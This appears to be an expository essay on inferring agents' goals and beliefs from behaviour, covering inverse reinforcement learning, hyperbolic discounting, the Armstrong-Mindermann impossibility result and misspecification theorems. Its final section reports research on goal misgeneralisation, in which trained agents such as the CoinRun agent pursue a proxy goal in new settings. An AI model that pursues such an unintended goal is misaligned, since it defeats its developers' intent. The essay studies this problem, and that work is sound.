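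A nurse who gives a patient a deadly powder may mistakenly believe it is harmless, or may know it is deadly and not care. Both explanations make it equally probable that the nurse gives the powder, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it happen doesn't change the odds between them. An observer who thinks mistaken nurses are five times as common as callous ones will still think, after the patient dies, that this nurse is five times as likely to have been mistaken as callous.

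### Temptation and ignorance

Baker and colleagues' student may have false beliefs, but apart from random errors he plans well. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) add a systematic planning fault. Their agents may discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Such an agent may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

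In one of their examples, Alice sets out by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. An identical donut shop was closer to where she started, so she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along. Their program finds two good explanations. Either Alice chooses very erratically, or she prefers the café but didn't foresee that the donuts would tempt her. The second explanation requires that her preference for the café be too weak for her to resist the donuts.

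Beth has similar tastes but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting shop. She seems to know that she might give in if she passed it. But if a noodle shop is closed that day, and she might not know it, she may have taken that route because she wanted noodles. The program keeps both explanations. Wanting noodles explains her route well only if she liked them a lot and was fairly sure the shop was open, so the program has to infer her belief and her desire together.

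Evans and colleagues fix the map, the list of places to eat and the form of the discounting, then infer together what the agent likes, what she believes, how impatient she is and how erratically she chooses. When an agent chose donuts on two occasions and the café on one, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A program that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. The 59 per cent depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes erratic choices less likely.

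To check the program's conclusions, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the agent preferred the café, learned that she knew the facts, and then rated several explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation and avoiding it. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading preferences in simple, familiar situations. This seems reasonable for a choice about donuts, but agreement with people's judgements is weaker evidence than agreement with what a real Alice wanted.

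### When the observer already knows the goal

Inferring beliefs is easier when the goal is known. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues told 176 people that an agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The participants could see the agent's path but not the carts. On one path, he looked at the north spot, then the west, and returned to the north to eat without checking the east. The participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan one in the west, presumably closed. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have checked the east for the Afghan one. Over 19 paths, the model's predictions and people's answers had a correlation of 0.91. The study of tennis servers that Rawat and Rust describe also relies on a known goal, because a server's goal is to win.

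Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the idea to people who misunderstand the controls of a machine. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so someone landing a simulated spacecraft may brake too late and overshoot. An observer who assumes that she understands the craft might infer that she meant to land where she did. Reddy and colleagues avoid this mistake as follows:

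1. They watch the user attempt tasks whose goals they know.
2. They find the beliefs about the controls that would make her actions most probable, assuming that she acts almost optimally given those beliefs.
3. They use these beliefs to work out what she is trying to do in a new task.

A single task isn't enough, because her actions would also fit the belief that every action takes her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that her beliefs are fairly close to the truth, or both. In the earlier example with ten states and two actions, the agent's beliefs had 180 unknown numbers, and a policy gave only ten numbers from which to infer them. Each new task with a known reward gives ten more, so an observer who assumed nothing else would need at least 18 tasks.

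Reddy and colleagues could measure the error directly for simulated users because they had chosen those users' beliefs. The method recovered the beliefs accurately. A standard IRL algorithm learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the users understood the controls, but learned accurate ones when given the recovered beliefs. Nobody knew the true beliefs of the 12 people who then played the spacecraft game, but the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the real controls did, and a program that used those beliefs to correct the players' commands helped them play. This improvement is more convincing evidence than agreement with human judges, because corrections based on badly mistaken inferences would probably have made the players' landings worse.

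The method can in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. To use their approach, a hospital would need a task in which it knew the nurse's goal. It could ask her to sort the jars during a stock check and see whether she put the poison with the medicines. But a nurse planning a murder might put it there on purpose, so that her record would later support a claim that she didn't know it was poison.

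### Estimating both from one record

Some methods try to infer rewards and beliefs about the environment together, without a set of tasks with known goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) uses the fact that an expert's choices depend on both what she wants and what she thinks her actions will do. Her choices can therefore help an observer learn how the environment works when the observer has seen too few outcomes to learn it from those alone. This is useful if the expert is right about the environment, but if she is wrong, the observer may mistake her false belief for a fact.

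Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the expert's beliefs to be false and include a prior for how accurate they are. A prior that treats the beliefs as certainly true amounts to rational expectations, and a less confident prior allows for more error in them. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the method outperformed the leading methods that also learn from a fixed record. Its policy was robust when the prior treated the expert's beliefs as highly accurate. A machine can perform well after learning from the expert even if the method has misjudged what the expert believed, so these results are weak evidence that the method can detect a false belief.

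The prior on accuracy would also decide the case of the two nurses. Suppose nine in ten of the ward's unlabelled jars hold poison, and the observer thinks a nurse is ten times as likely to believe the true figure as the false figure of one in ten. If callous and well-meaning nurses are equally common, he will put the odds at ten to one that the nurse was callous. If only one jar in ten holds poison, the same prior makes it ten to one that the same action came from a well-meaning nurse, who was unlucky rather than mistaken.

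An agent's beliefs may also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. The paper assumes either that her average regret (the amount she loses by not having acted better) shrinks towards zero, or that her choices settle into the softmax pattern. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Like rational expectations, this approach suits decisions that an agent makes many times, so it does not suit a nurse's first encounter with an unlabelled jar.

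### Letting a language model write the list

Considering every possibility by hand soon becomes impractical. An investigator who arrives after the event, for example, has to consider where an agent came from as well as where it was going. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer goals from a single snapshot of such a scene. An earlier method had simulated more than 300,000 paths for each possible goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues needed about ten, because they traced paths backwards from the snapshot, much as graphics software traces light back from a camera. Their method reduces the computation, but somebody still has to list the possible goals.

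*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model for that job. The system, also called AutoToM, answers questions about the people in a story. The language model picks out what happened, suggests a few possible beliefs and goals, and estimates how probable each would make the person's actions. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds another mental state or an earlier moment in the story and tries again. Using GPT-4o, it answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. The score rose only to 82.7 per cent when researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand.

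Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a large language model to estimate how probable each action is, and correct the estimates with a small model trained on simulated households. They tested the method on MMToM-QA, one of the same five benchmarks, which has 600 questions about videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment. The method scored 81.3 per cent, against 75.5 for AutoToM and 93.0 for people. It did better on questions about beliefs (87.1 per cent) than on questions about goals (76.9 per cent). When the researchers moved the stories to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space, the score stayed close to 80 per cent. Both systems used language models from 2024, so newer models would probably raise their scores.

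### Questions with an answer key

High scores on these benchmarks don't show that a system could tell the mistaken nurse from the callous one. In one story AutoToM was tested on, a florist called Kavya wants to make a beautiful bouquet of fresh roses for a customer's anniversary. A monkey damages the roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM had to judge whether she believes the roses are fresh. It started with a probability of 50 per cent, then took her action and goal into account, since someone who wants fresh roses would not knowingly use damaged ones. But the story states her goal and says that she didn't know about the monkey. Without those two statements, the same action would fit a florist who had seen the damage and wanted to spoil the anniversary.

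The questions in MMToM-QA are harder, because a person who walks past a basket to a cabinet might have any of several goals and beliefs. Even so, people are unlikely to have scored 93 per cent unless the evidence, together with ordinary assumptions about what people want, nearly always pointed to one answer. Cases in which a false belief and a bad objective explain the behaviour equally well are of little use in a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong.

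Both systems could go wrong in such a case. AutoToM favours models that make its answer more certain, which is sensible when the evidence settles the question but risky otherwise. The planner picks whichever explanation makes the observed actions most probable. The two nurses' explanations should make those actions equally probable, so small errors in the language model's estimates would determine which one it picks.

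A better test would use pairs of stories in which a nurse gives the same powder with the same expression. In one story she thinks it is probably medicine, and in the other she hardly minds if it is poison. Halfway through, a system should report that it can't tell which reason she has. Both stories could then introduce a drug that everyone, including the nurse, knows kills half the patients who take it. The system should favour the second reason if she gives the drug and the first if she doesn't.

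## What if the observer is wrong about how the agent plans?

Every method described so far assumes something about how the agent plans. But the observer may have no idea how it plans, or may be slightly wrong about it.

### A planner that could be anything

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer if he knows what an agent would do in every situation but assumes nothing about its planner. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So if a nurse has spent thirty years curing her patients, this observer still can't tell whether she wants them cured or dead.

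The same problem stops an observer who uses Bayes' rule. To calculate the probability that a nurse with a given goal would act as she did, he must already have a view about how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is.

Watching the nurse in new surroundings no longer helps if the observer is wrong about how she plans. With an improved drug, the observer could tell the nurse who wanted cures from the nurse who wanted deaths, because both planned well. Suppose a third nurse values a cure at −10, illness at −3 and death at 0, but follows the softmax formula with its sign reversed, so she favours whichever option is worse by her own standards. The original drug, which cures half of those who take it, is worth −5 to her, against −3 for leaving the patient alone, so she gives it 88 per cent of the time. The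 improved drug is worth −9, so she gives it almost every time. The nurse who wants cures behaves the same way with both drugs.

Telling a nurse the facts doesn't reveal her goal either. A malicious nurse who learns that a jar certainly holds poison will still give it to her patient. So will a nurse who wants her patient to live but always does the opposite of what would keep the patient alive.

A machine that has to act on a guess about someone's reward function could therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever the machine does, some reward function will make its regret at least half of the largest possible. The reasoning is short:

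1. Take the reward function R with the widest gap between the best and worst possible behaviour, and call that gap M.
2. Suppose that the machine falls short of the best behaviour by *x* under R. It then does better than the worst behaviour by M − *x*.
3. If the person's reward function is really −R, the best and worst behaviour change places, so the machine falls short by M − *x*.
4. Either *x* or M − *x* must be at least half of M.

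If a person's behaviour is consistent with both a reward function R and its negative, −R, the machine can't guard against both possibilities. This is a worst case, though, and the result doesn't establish how often a guess would turn out so badly.

### The villain and the saint

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour at all. They call them degenerate, because none of them tells the observer anything about the agent that he didn't already know from its policy. Applied to a nurse, they are as follows:

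| What the nurse wants | How she plans | What a machine serving that goal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | She does the same things whatever her goal is | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does (1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others) | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her, including her mistakes |
| To avoid what she does (−1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others) | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything she would not do |

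The first two explanations imply that the nurse never makes a mistake, and the third implies that she makes one every time she acts. An observer who accepts any of them can no longer tell her mistakes from the things she meant to do.

The observer can build another alternative from whatever explanation they already favour. If that explanation pairs a planner *p* with a reward function R, then −*p* is the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Applying −*p* to −R gives the same policy as applying *p* to R, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, if *p* plans well and R places a high value on a patient's death, (*p*, R) describes an agent that wants the patient dead and poisons them competently, while (−*p*, −R) describes an agent that wants the patient to live but plans so badly that it poisons them in exactly the same way.

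Good behaviour can also come from a bad goal pursued incompetently. A seemingly devoted nurse whose patients have recovered for thirty years may have been trying to murder them and failing every time.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most people would reject the bungling murderer as far-fetched. Scientists often reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In a common version of the rule, each extra bit in the program halves the explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

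They argue that this rule favours the wrong explanations:

1. Anyone with a program for a planner and a reward function can apply one to the other and get the policy. This takes only a few more lines, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
2. Each of the three degenerate explanations consists of the policy and a few more lines. They are therefore among the shortest explanations possible.
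3. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes, and how bad they were. It probably needs more information than the policy contains, which would make it longer.
4. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward function takes very little code. The saint who always errs is therefore about as simple as the competent villain.

Step 3 is a conjecture supported by examples. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of one person's errors would have to include how strongly such digits affect her, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds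 after hearing an argument. So an explanation that matches someone's judgement of the nurse has to include information about that person as well as the nurse.

Step 3 may still be wrong. A complete list of a chess program's replies to every position would fill many libraries, and the shortest description of those replies is probably the program itself, including the way it scores positions. If people are like chess programs in this respect, the shortest description of the nurse's policy might already contain her goal and her way of planning. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, which would be an improvement but would still give the observer no reason to choose it.

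The argument is also less formal than its theorems make it look. A program's length depends on the computer language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. How short these programs must be is a matter of judgement, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a sensible explanation only as one that fits human judgements about rationality, and they point out that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

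Step 4 is the most convincing part because it doesn't depend on step 3. "About as simple" still allows a difference of ten bits, which would favour one explanation by a thousand to one. But the choice of language determines whether the villain explanation or the saint explanation has that advantage, so it would be odd to convict a nurse on that basis.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which no observation can supply. For example, the observer might assume that nurses usually want their patients to live, and that a nurse's distress on learning of a death shows she didn't intend it. Her distress is just more behaviour, so without the second assumption it would also fit a murderer who is pleased but very bad at expressing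 joy.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn by watching each other. Their agreement doesn't prove these assumptions true. The assumptions are probably more reliable when the observer and the agent are alike, because the observer can then ask what he would have been trying to do in the agent's place. An AI system may differ from its observer in ways that make this method unreliable.

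Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to get the assumptions about how people plan from biology instead. The observer would assume that people's apparent errors are the best use they could make of limited thinking time in the surroundings where they evolved, and would work out their planner from first principles. This would also require people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

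Other researchers try to learn the planner from data. One attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it until it fits an agent with systematic faults. An observer can also train a model of the planner on tasks where he already knows the agent's goal. Both approaches rely on normative assumptions. Starting close to noisy rationality makes the observer unlikely to conclude that the agent is a saint who always errs, and training on tasks with known goals requires somebody to know already what the agent wanted.

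Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a method in 2019 that learns the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that it faces significant practical challenges. Armstrong and Mindermann's results don't rule out such a method, because those results concern an observer who learns both at once from a single record of behaviour. An observer who knows nothing about the planner is an extreme case. Most observers have a rough idea of how the agent plans, and for them it matters more how much harm a small error can do.

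### Nine days of procrastination

In an essay on how IRL can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The task takes 1 unit of effort and brings a reward, which is slightly larger if she finishes early. A perfect planner would do it on the first day or not at all, but she, like many people, leaves it until the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two programs on this record. The first modelled her as planning well apart from random errors. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, meaning that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, that estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the program could account for her behaviour only by treating it as largely random. The second program allowed that she might discount hyperbolically,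 and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

A program's predictions may not reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that has her goal right but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could do worse. An observer who picks the program with the better record may therefore pick the one that is wrong about what she wants.

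The observer can also be wrong about what the agent was able to do. If he thinks a nurse could have fetched an antidote when the cabinet was in fact locked, he may conclude that she wanted her patient to die.

### How wrong the observer can afford to be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out which errors about the planner are safe. The observer assumes one planner and the agent has another. Here a planner includes the discount factor and the transition probabilities that the agent uses. The assumed planner is robust to the error if it meets four conditions:

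1. Whatever the agent's reward function is, any reward function that the observer infers from its behaviour is within a chosen distance of it.
2. The observer would also have stayed within that distance if his assumption had been correct. Otherwise he could pass the first test only because two errors happened to cancel out.
3. The assumed planner can produce every policy that the agent's planner can, so the observer never sees behaviour that he has no way to explain.
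4. The two planners are different, because otherwise there is no error to be robust to.

For this, Skalse and Abate need a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. They first remove the differences that never affect how the agent ranks policies, which are potential shaping, redistribution of reward between an action's outcomes, and scale, and then measure what remains. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 is typical of two unrelated reward functions. Subtracting one reward function from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal but not what the agent wants, while a nurse who values a cure at 0.001 and one who values it at −0.001 have almost identical numbers and opposite goals.

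An observer who assumes a perfect planner can't tolerate any error, except in one trivial case. A perfect planner's behaviour shows which policy it ranks first but not how it ranks the others, so the assumption already fails the second condition if the permitted distance is small.

The two noisy models, the softmax formula and its maximum entropy version, do better. An observer who uses either can be wrong about the amount of noise, σ, by any amount and still rank every policy as a nurse does, though he will misjudge the size of her rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error he can make if he wants that ranking to be exactly right. If he accepts a small inaccuracy, he can also make errors that have the same effect on her behaviour as a small change in her rewards. This has limited practical use, because he would have to know her planner to check whether his error was of this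 kind.

### One hundredth of a discount factor

Errors about the agent's patience are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor for the agent, the goals he infers are not guaranteed to be closer than a distance of 0.5 to the agent's true goals. This holds for each of the standard models in any environment where the agent's actions affect what happens.

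To see why, suppose a nurse can give a medicine at once, or check the label first and give it one step later. Checking is worth 2 to her and giving the medicine is worth 0 either way. Her discount factor is 0.9 and σ is 1, so she checks 88 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.91 could infer that she hates checking (−362) but greatly values giving a medicine she has checked (400). By his calculation, checking first is worth −362 + 0.91 × 400 = 2 in total, which fits her behaviour exactly. With her true discount factor, the same rewards would make checking first worth −362 + 0.9 × 400 = −2, and she would check only 12 per cent of the time.

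Few observers would choose those rewards over a simple reward of 2 for checking. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of strange reward functions can break the guarantee. They suggest that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out such functions in advance, provided he doesn't rule out the true one.

But a small error about patience can also mislead an observer whose assumptions about rewards are ordinary. Suppose a student is only just willing to give up 1 unit of pleasure now for a nursing qualification she will receive in 100 weeks. The qualification must be worth about 2.7 to her when it arrives if her weekly discount factor is 0.99, and about 7.5 if it is 0.98. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary much more than this, so the observer could easily be wrong by a factor of three about how much she wants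 to be a nurse.

### Slightly wrong about what she believes

Skalse and Abate prove the same about the agent's beliefs about transition probabilities. Even a tiny error about a nurse's beliefs can therefore leave the observer with no guarantee about her goals.

Take the nurse who values the original drug at 5 and leaving the patient alone at 3. She knows that the cure rate is 50 per cent. An observer who thinks she believes it is 51 per cent could infer that she values a cure at 201 and a death at −199, since 0.51 × 201 − 0.49 × 199 = 5. But at the 50 per cent rate she actually believes, those rewards would make the drug worth only 1, and she would give it 12 per cent of the time. These numbers are as strange as the ones for checking the label, and the same reply applies.

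When the error about beliefs is larger, the observer can be misled even if the rewards aren't strange. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it chooses "right", it is equally likely to move right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives it 1 for each of these moves. Another gives it −1 for moving straight right, 3 for one diagonal move and 1 for the other. Both average 1, and leftward moves have the opposite values, so an agent with either reward function will choose "right". On a dry floor, where the agent moves exactly as it chooses, an agent with the first reward function would still go right, but one with the second would go left. An observer who doesn't know that the floor is slippery will conclude that both agents prefer moving right to moving left, which is the opposite of the second agent's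 preference.

Errors in the record of an agent's behaviour can lead to similar mistakes about its goals. Suppose a noisily rational nurse must choose between a medicine that always cures and a poison that always kills. If she values a cure 0.001 more than a death, she will choose the medicine 50.025 per cent of the time; if she values a death 0.001 more, she will choose it 49.975 per cent of the time. An observer could not tell these cases apart from any realistic record, although the nurse's goals are opposite. Skalse and Abate accept that such indifferent agents are unlikely. However, they prove that the problem remains even if the observer considers only larger rewards, because potential shaping can make large rewards cancel out and leave the agent almost indifferent.

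They conclude that people should be cautious about using IRL to learn someone's real preferences, and should check the inferred reward functions carefully. That seems right, although worst-case theorems can't show how often ordinary inferences go wrong. They also recommend combining IRL with other sources of data and developing methods that cope better with errors, such as one Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 for observers who are wrong about how the environment works.

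### The unused gym membership

So far the observer has been wrong only about the size of the discount factor, but he may also be wrong to assume that there is a single one. The standard models use exponential discounting, which applies the same factor to each step of delay, but many psychological studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer can learn about people who discount hyperbolically or in any other way.

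Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. She divides a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Her preference has reversed because the effort is now immediate, even though her rewards and her way of discounting haven't changed. They cite an old result that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

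What she does depends on how she deals with the reversal:

- A resolute person sticks to her original plan, so she joins and exercises.
- A naive person doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees it and sees no point in paying for a gym that she won't use, so she never joins.

All three want the same things, yet an observer who assumed exponential discounting would probably conclude that only the resolute person values fitness. The naive person joins and then goes home, which costs her 1 and brings her nothing, so the observer would have to suppose that she enjoys paying for gym memberships or that she made a random error. She may be akratic too, if she still thinks as she leaves that she ought to exercise.

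An observer can avoid these mistakes if he knows exactly how a person discounts and whether she is naive or sophisticated. He can then recover her reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. But Skalse and Abate prove that this is often not enough to determine what would be best for her if she discounted exponentially. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, another reward function fits her behaviour equally well but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discount factor matches how she discounts the first step.

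For example, the man deciding whether to go out drinking gets 5 units of pleasure from the evening and 8 units of pain the next day, whatever he does that day. If he discounts hyperbolically, as the gym member does, the evening is worth 5 − 8/2 = 1 to him. A second man gets 1 unit of pleasure from a quiet drink and no pain the next day. If both are noisily rational, they will go out equally often. But with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the first man's evening would be worth 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, while the second man's would still be worth 1. A friend who wanted each man to do what a more patient version of himself would choose should keep the first at home and leave the second alone, but he can't tell from their behaviour which is which.

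The friend also has to decide whether to favour the more patient version of the man. That requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which the friend can't derive from the exact shape of the man's discounting.

### Mistakes that help the observer

Experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested IRL with many models of human error from psychology. An observer with the wrong model could make large errors about the reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This suggests that improving a model of human planning is worthwhile even if nobody can make it perfect.

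Irrationality can help inference, as Chan and colleagues argue in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*. An observer who knows about a person's fault may learn more from that person than from a perfect planner. Take the two nurses who gave the original drug 88 per cent of the time, one because she valued a cure at 10 and the other because she valued a death at 10. Suppose everyone on the ward overrates the drug and acts as if it cured 70 per cent of patients. The drug is then worth 7 to the nurse who wants cures, so she gives it 98 per cent of the time. It is worth only 3 to the nurse who wants deaths, the same as leaving the patient alone, so she gives it half the time. An observer who knows about the mistake can now tell which nurse wants cures from how often each gives the drug. Without the mistake, both would give it equally often, and their use of this drug alone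 would not distinguish them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also studied how sensitive these inferences are to a wrong model of the person. Many of their results require that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and that the fit worsens quickly for reward functions further from it. Under those conditions, a small error in the model can't shift the best-fitting reward very far. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether the fit normally worsens in this way. The objection is fair, but the conditions may be closer to true for an observer who has other reasons to exclude most of the candidates.

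The ward's mistake about the drug helps an observer only if he knows about it. If he thinks the nurses believe the true cure rate, he will conclude that the average value of a cure and a death is 7 for the first nurse and 3 for the second, when it is 5 for both. He could not detect the error from their choices about this drug, because his explanation fits those choices perfectly. He would do better to ask the nurses what they think the cure rate is.

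## Does past behaviour show what an AI system will do in a new setting?

The developers of an AI system have some evidence about its goals because they chose what to reward it for. But a system can earn the same reward in training by pursuing any of several goals, so the developers may still be wrong about which one it will pursue in a new setting.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game, to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that wanted coins and an agent that wanted to go right would have earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places.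 The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. One way to decide whether the agent is pursuing anything at all is to compare two explanations of its behaviour in the new setting, that it has some reward function or that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. This comparison requires a prior over reward functions and rules, so it depends on the observer's assumptions, as Bayesian IRL does.

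A false belief could also explain the agent's behaviour. Perhaps it wanted coins and assumed they were always at the far end. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent that wanted coins and recognised this one would have turned back, but one that could recognise coins only beside a wall might have kept jumping even if it wanted them.

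How often the agent in *CoinRun* got the coin would have been a misleading measure of whether it wanted the coin. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a simple program that cycled through three rightward moves did so in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The agent's behaviour could also be explained by a goal of reaching a tall wall, although Langosco and colleagues report further experiments that favour "go right". They found that the part of the agent that chooses moves had learned a direction as its substitute for the coin, while the part that predicts future reward had learned a location. The agent may therefore not have a single goal for an observer to infer.

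More varied training helps. When the researchers moved the coin in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide unless the cheese could appear across a fairly large area during training.

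Sometimes training doesn't determine the right behaviour in a new setting. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so the developers would have had to decide which one they wanted it to follow.

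### A medical AI with two possible world models

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict even if he knows what the system wants. They begin with strong assumptions:

- The observer can see the AI's utility, the quantity it is trying to maximise, as well as its decisions and their circumstances.
- The AI always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world.
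- The AI is grounded, which means that it has true beliefs about the probable results of every decision it could take in its training environment.
- The record includes every decision in every kind of situation, for example because the AI explored before settling on a policy.

This leaves only one thing to find out, which is what the AI believes would happen in circumstances it hasn't met.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of the types have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for 40 per cent of all patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the record but disagree about these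 patients:

| Treatment | Patients it helps in training | Patients it helps with the drug, according to model 1 | Patients it helps with the drug, according to model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model 1 will keep prescribing B, and an AI with model 2 will switch to A. The models differ only in how the treatments would work for three fifths of the patients if those patients had healthy blood pressure, which they never did in training. The record therefore can't show which model the AI has.

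The observer can sometimes rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing about the individual patient, he can check whether it might choose A as follows:

1. Assume the worst about B. Count only the patients who already had healthy blood pressure in training and did well on B, who are 40 per cent of the total.
2. Assume the best about A. Count the patients who already had healthy blood pressure and did well on A, who are 20 per cent, and add everyone whose blood pressure was not healthy, another 60 per cent. That makes 80 per cent.
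3. If B at its worst beats A at its best, the AI will not choose A.

The observer can't rule out A, because 40 is less than 80. He can't rule out B either, because A at its worst helps 20 per cent and B at its best helps everyone. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this test doesn't rule out a decision, some world model fits the record and makes the AI prefer that decision.

The test would succeed if most patients already resembled the new ones. Suppose nine in ten had healthy blood pressure in training, and B helped eight of those nine while A helped three. B would then help at least 80 per cent of patients and A at most 40, so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A. Records from several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out anything from any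 record of its past behaviour.

These limits allow for every world model that fits, however strange, so they can be much too cautious. If only 2 per cent of a system's training resembled the new setting, the simple test could never rule out a decision. Yet moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels changed what the CoinRun agents did. Trained systems evidently learn some of the fitting models more often than others, but the theorem doesn't show which.

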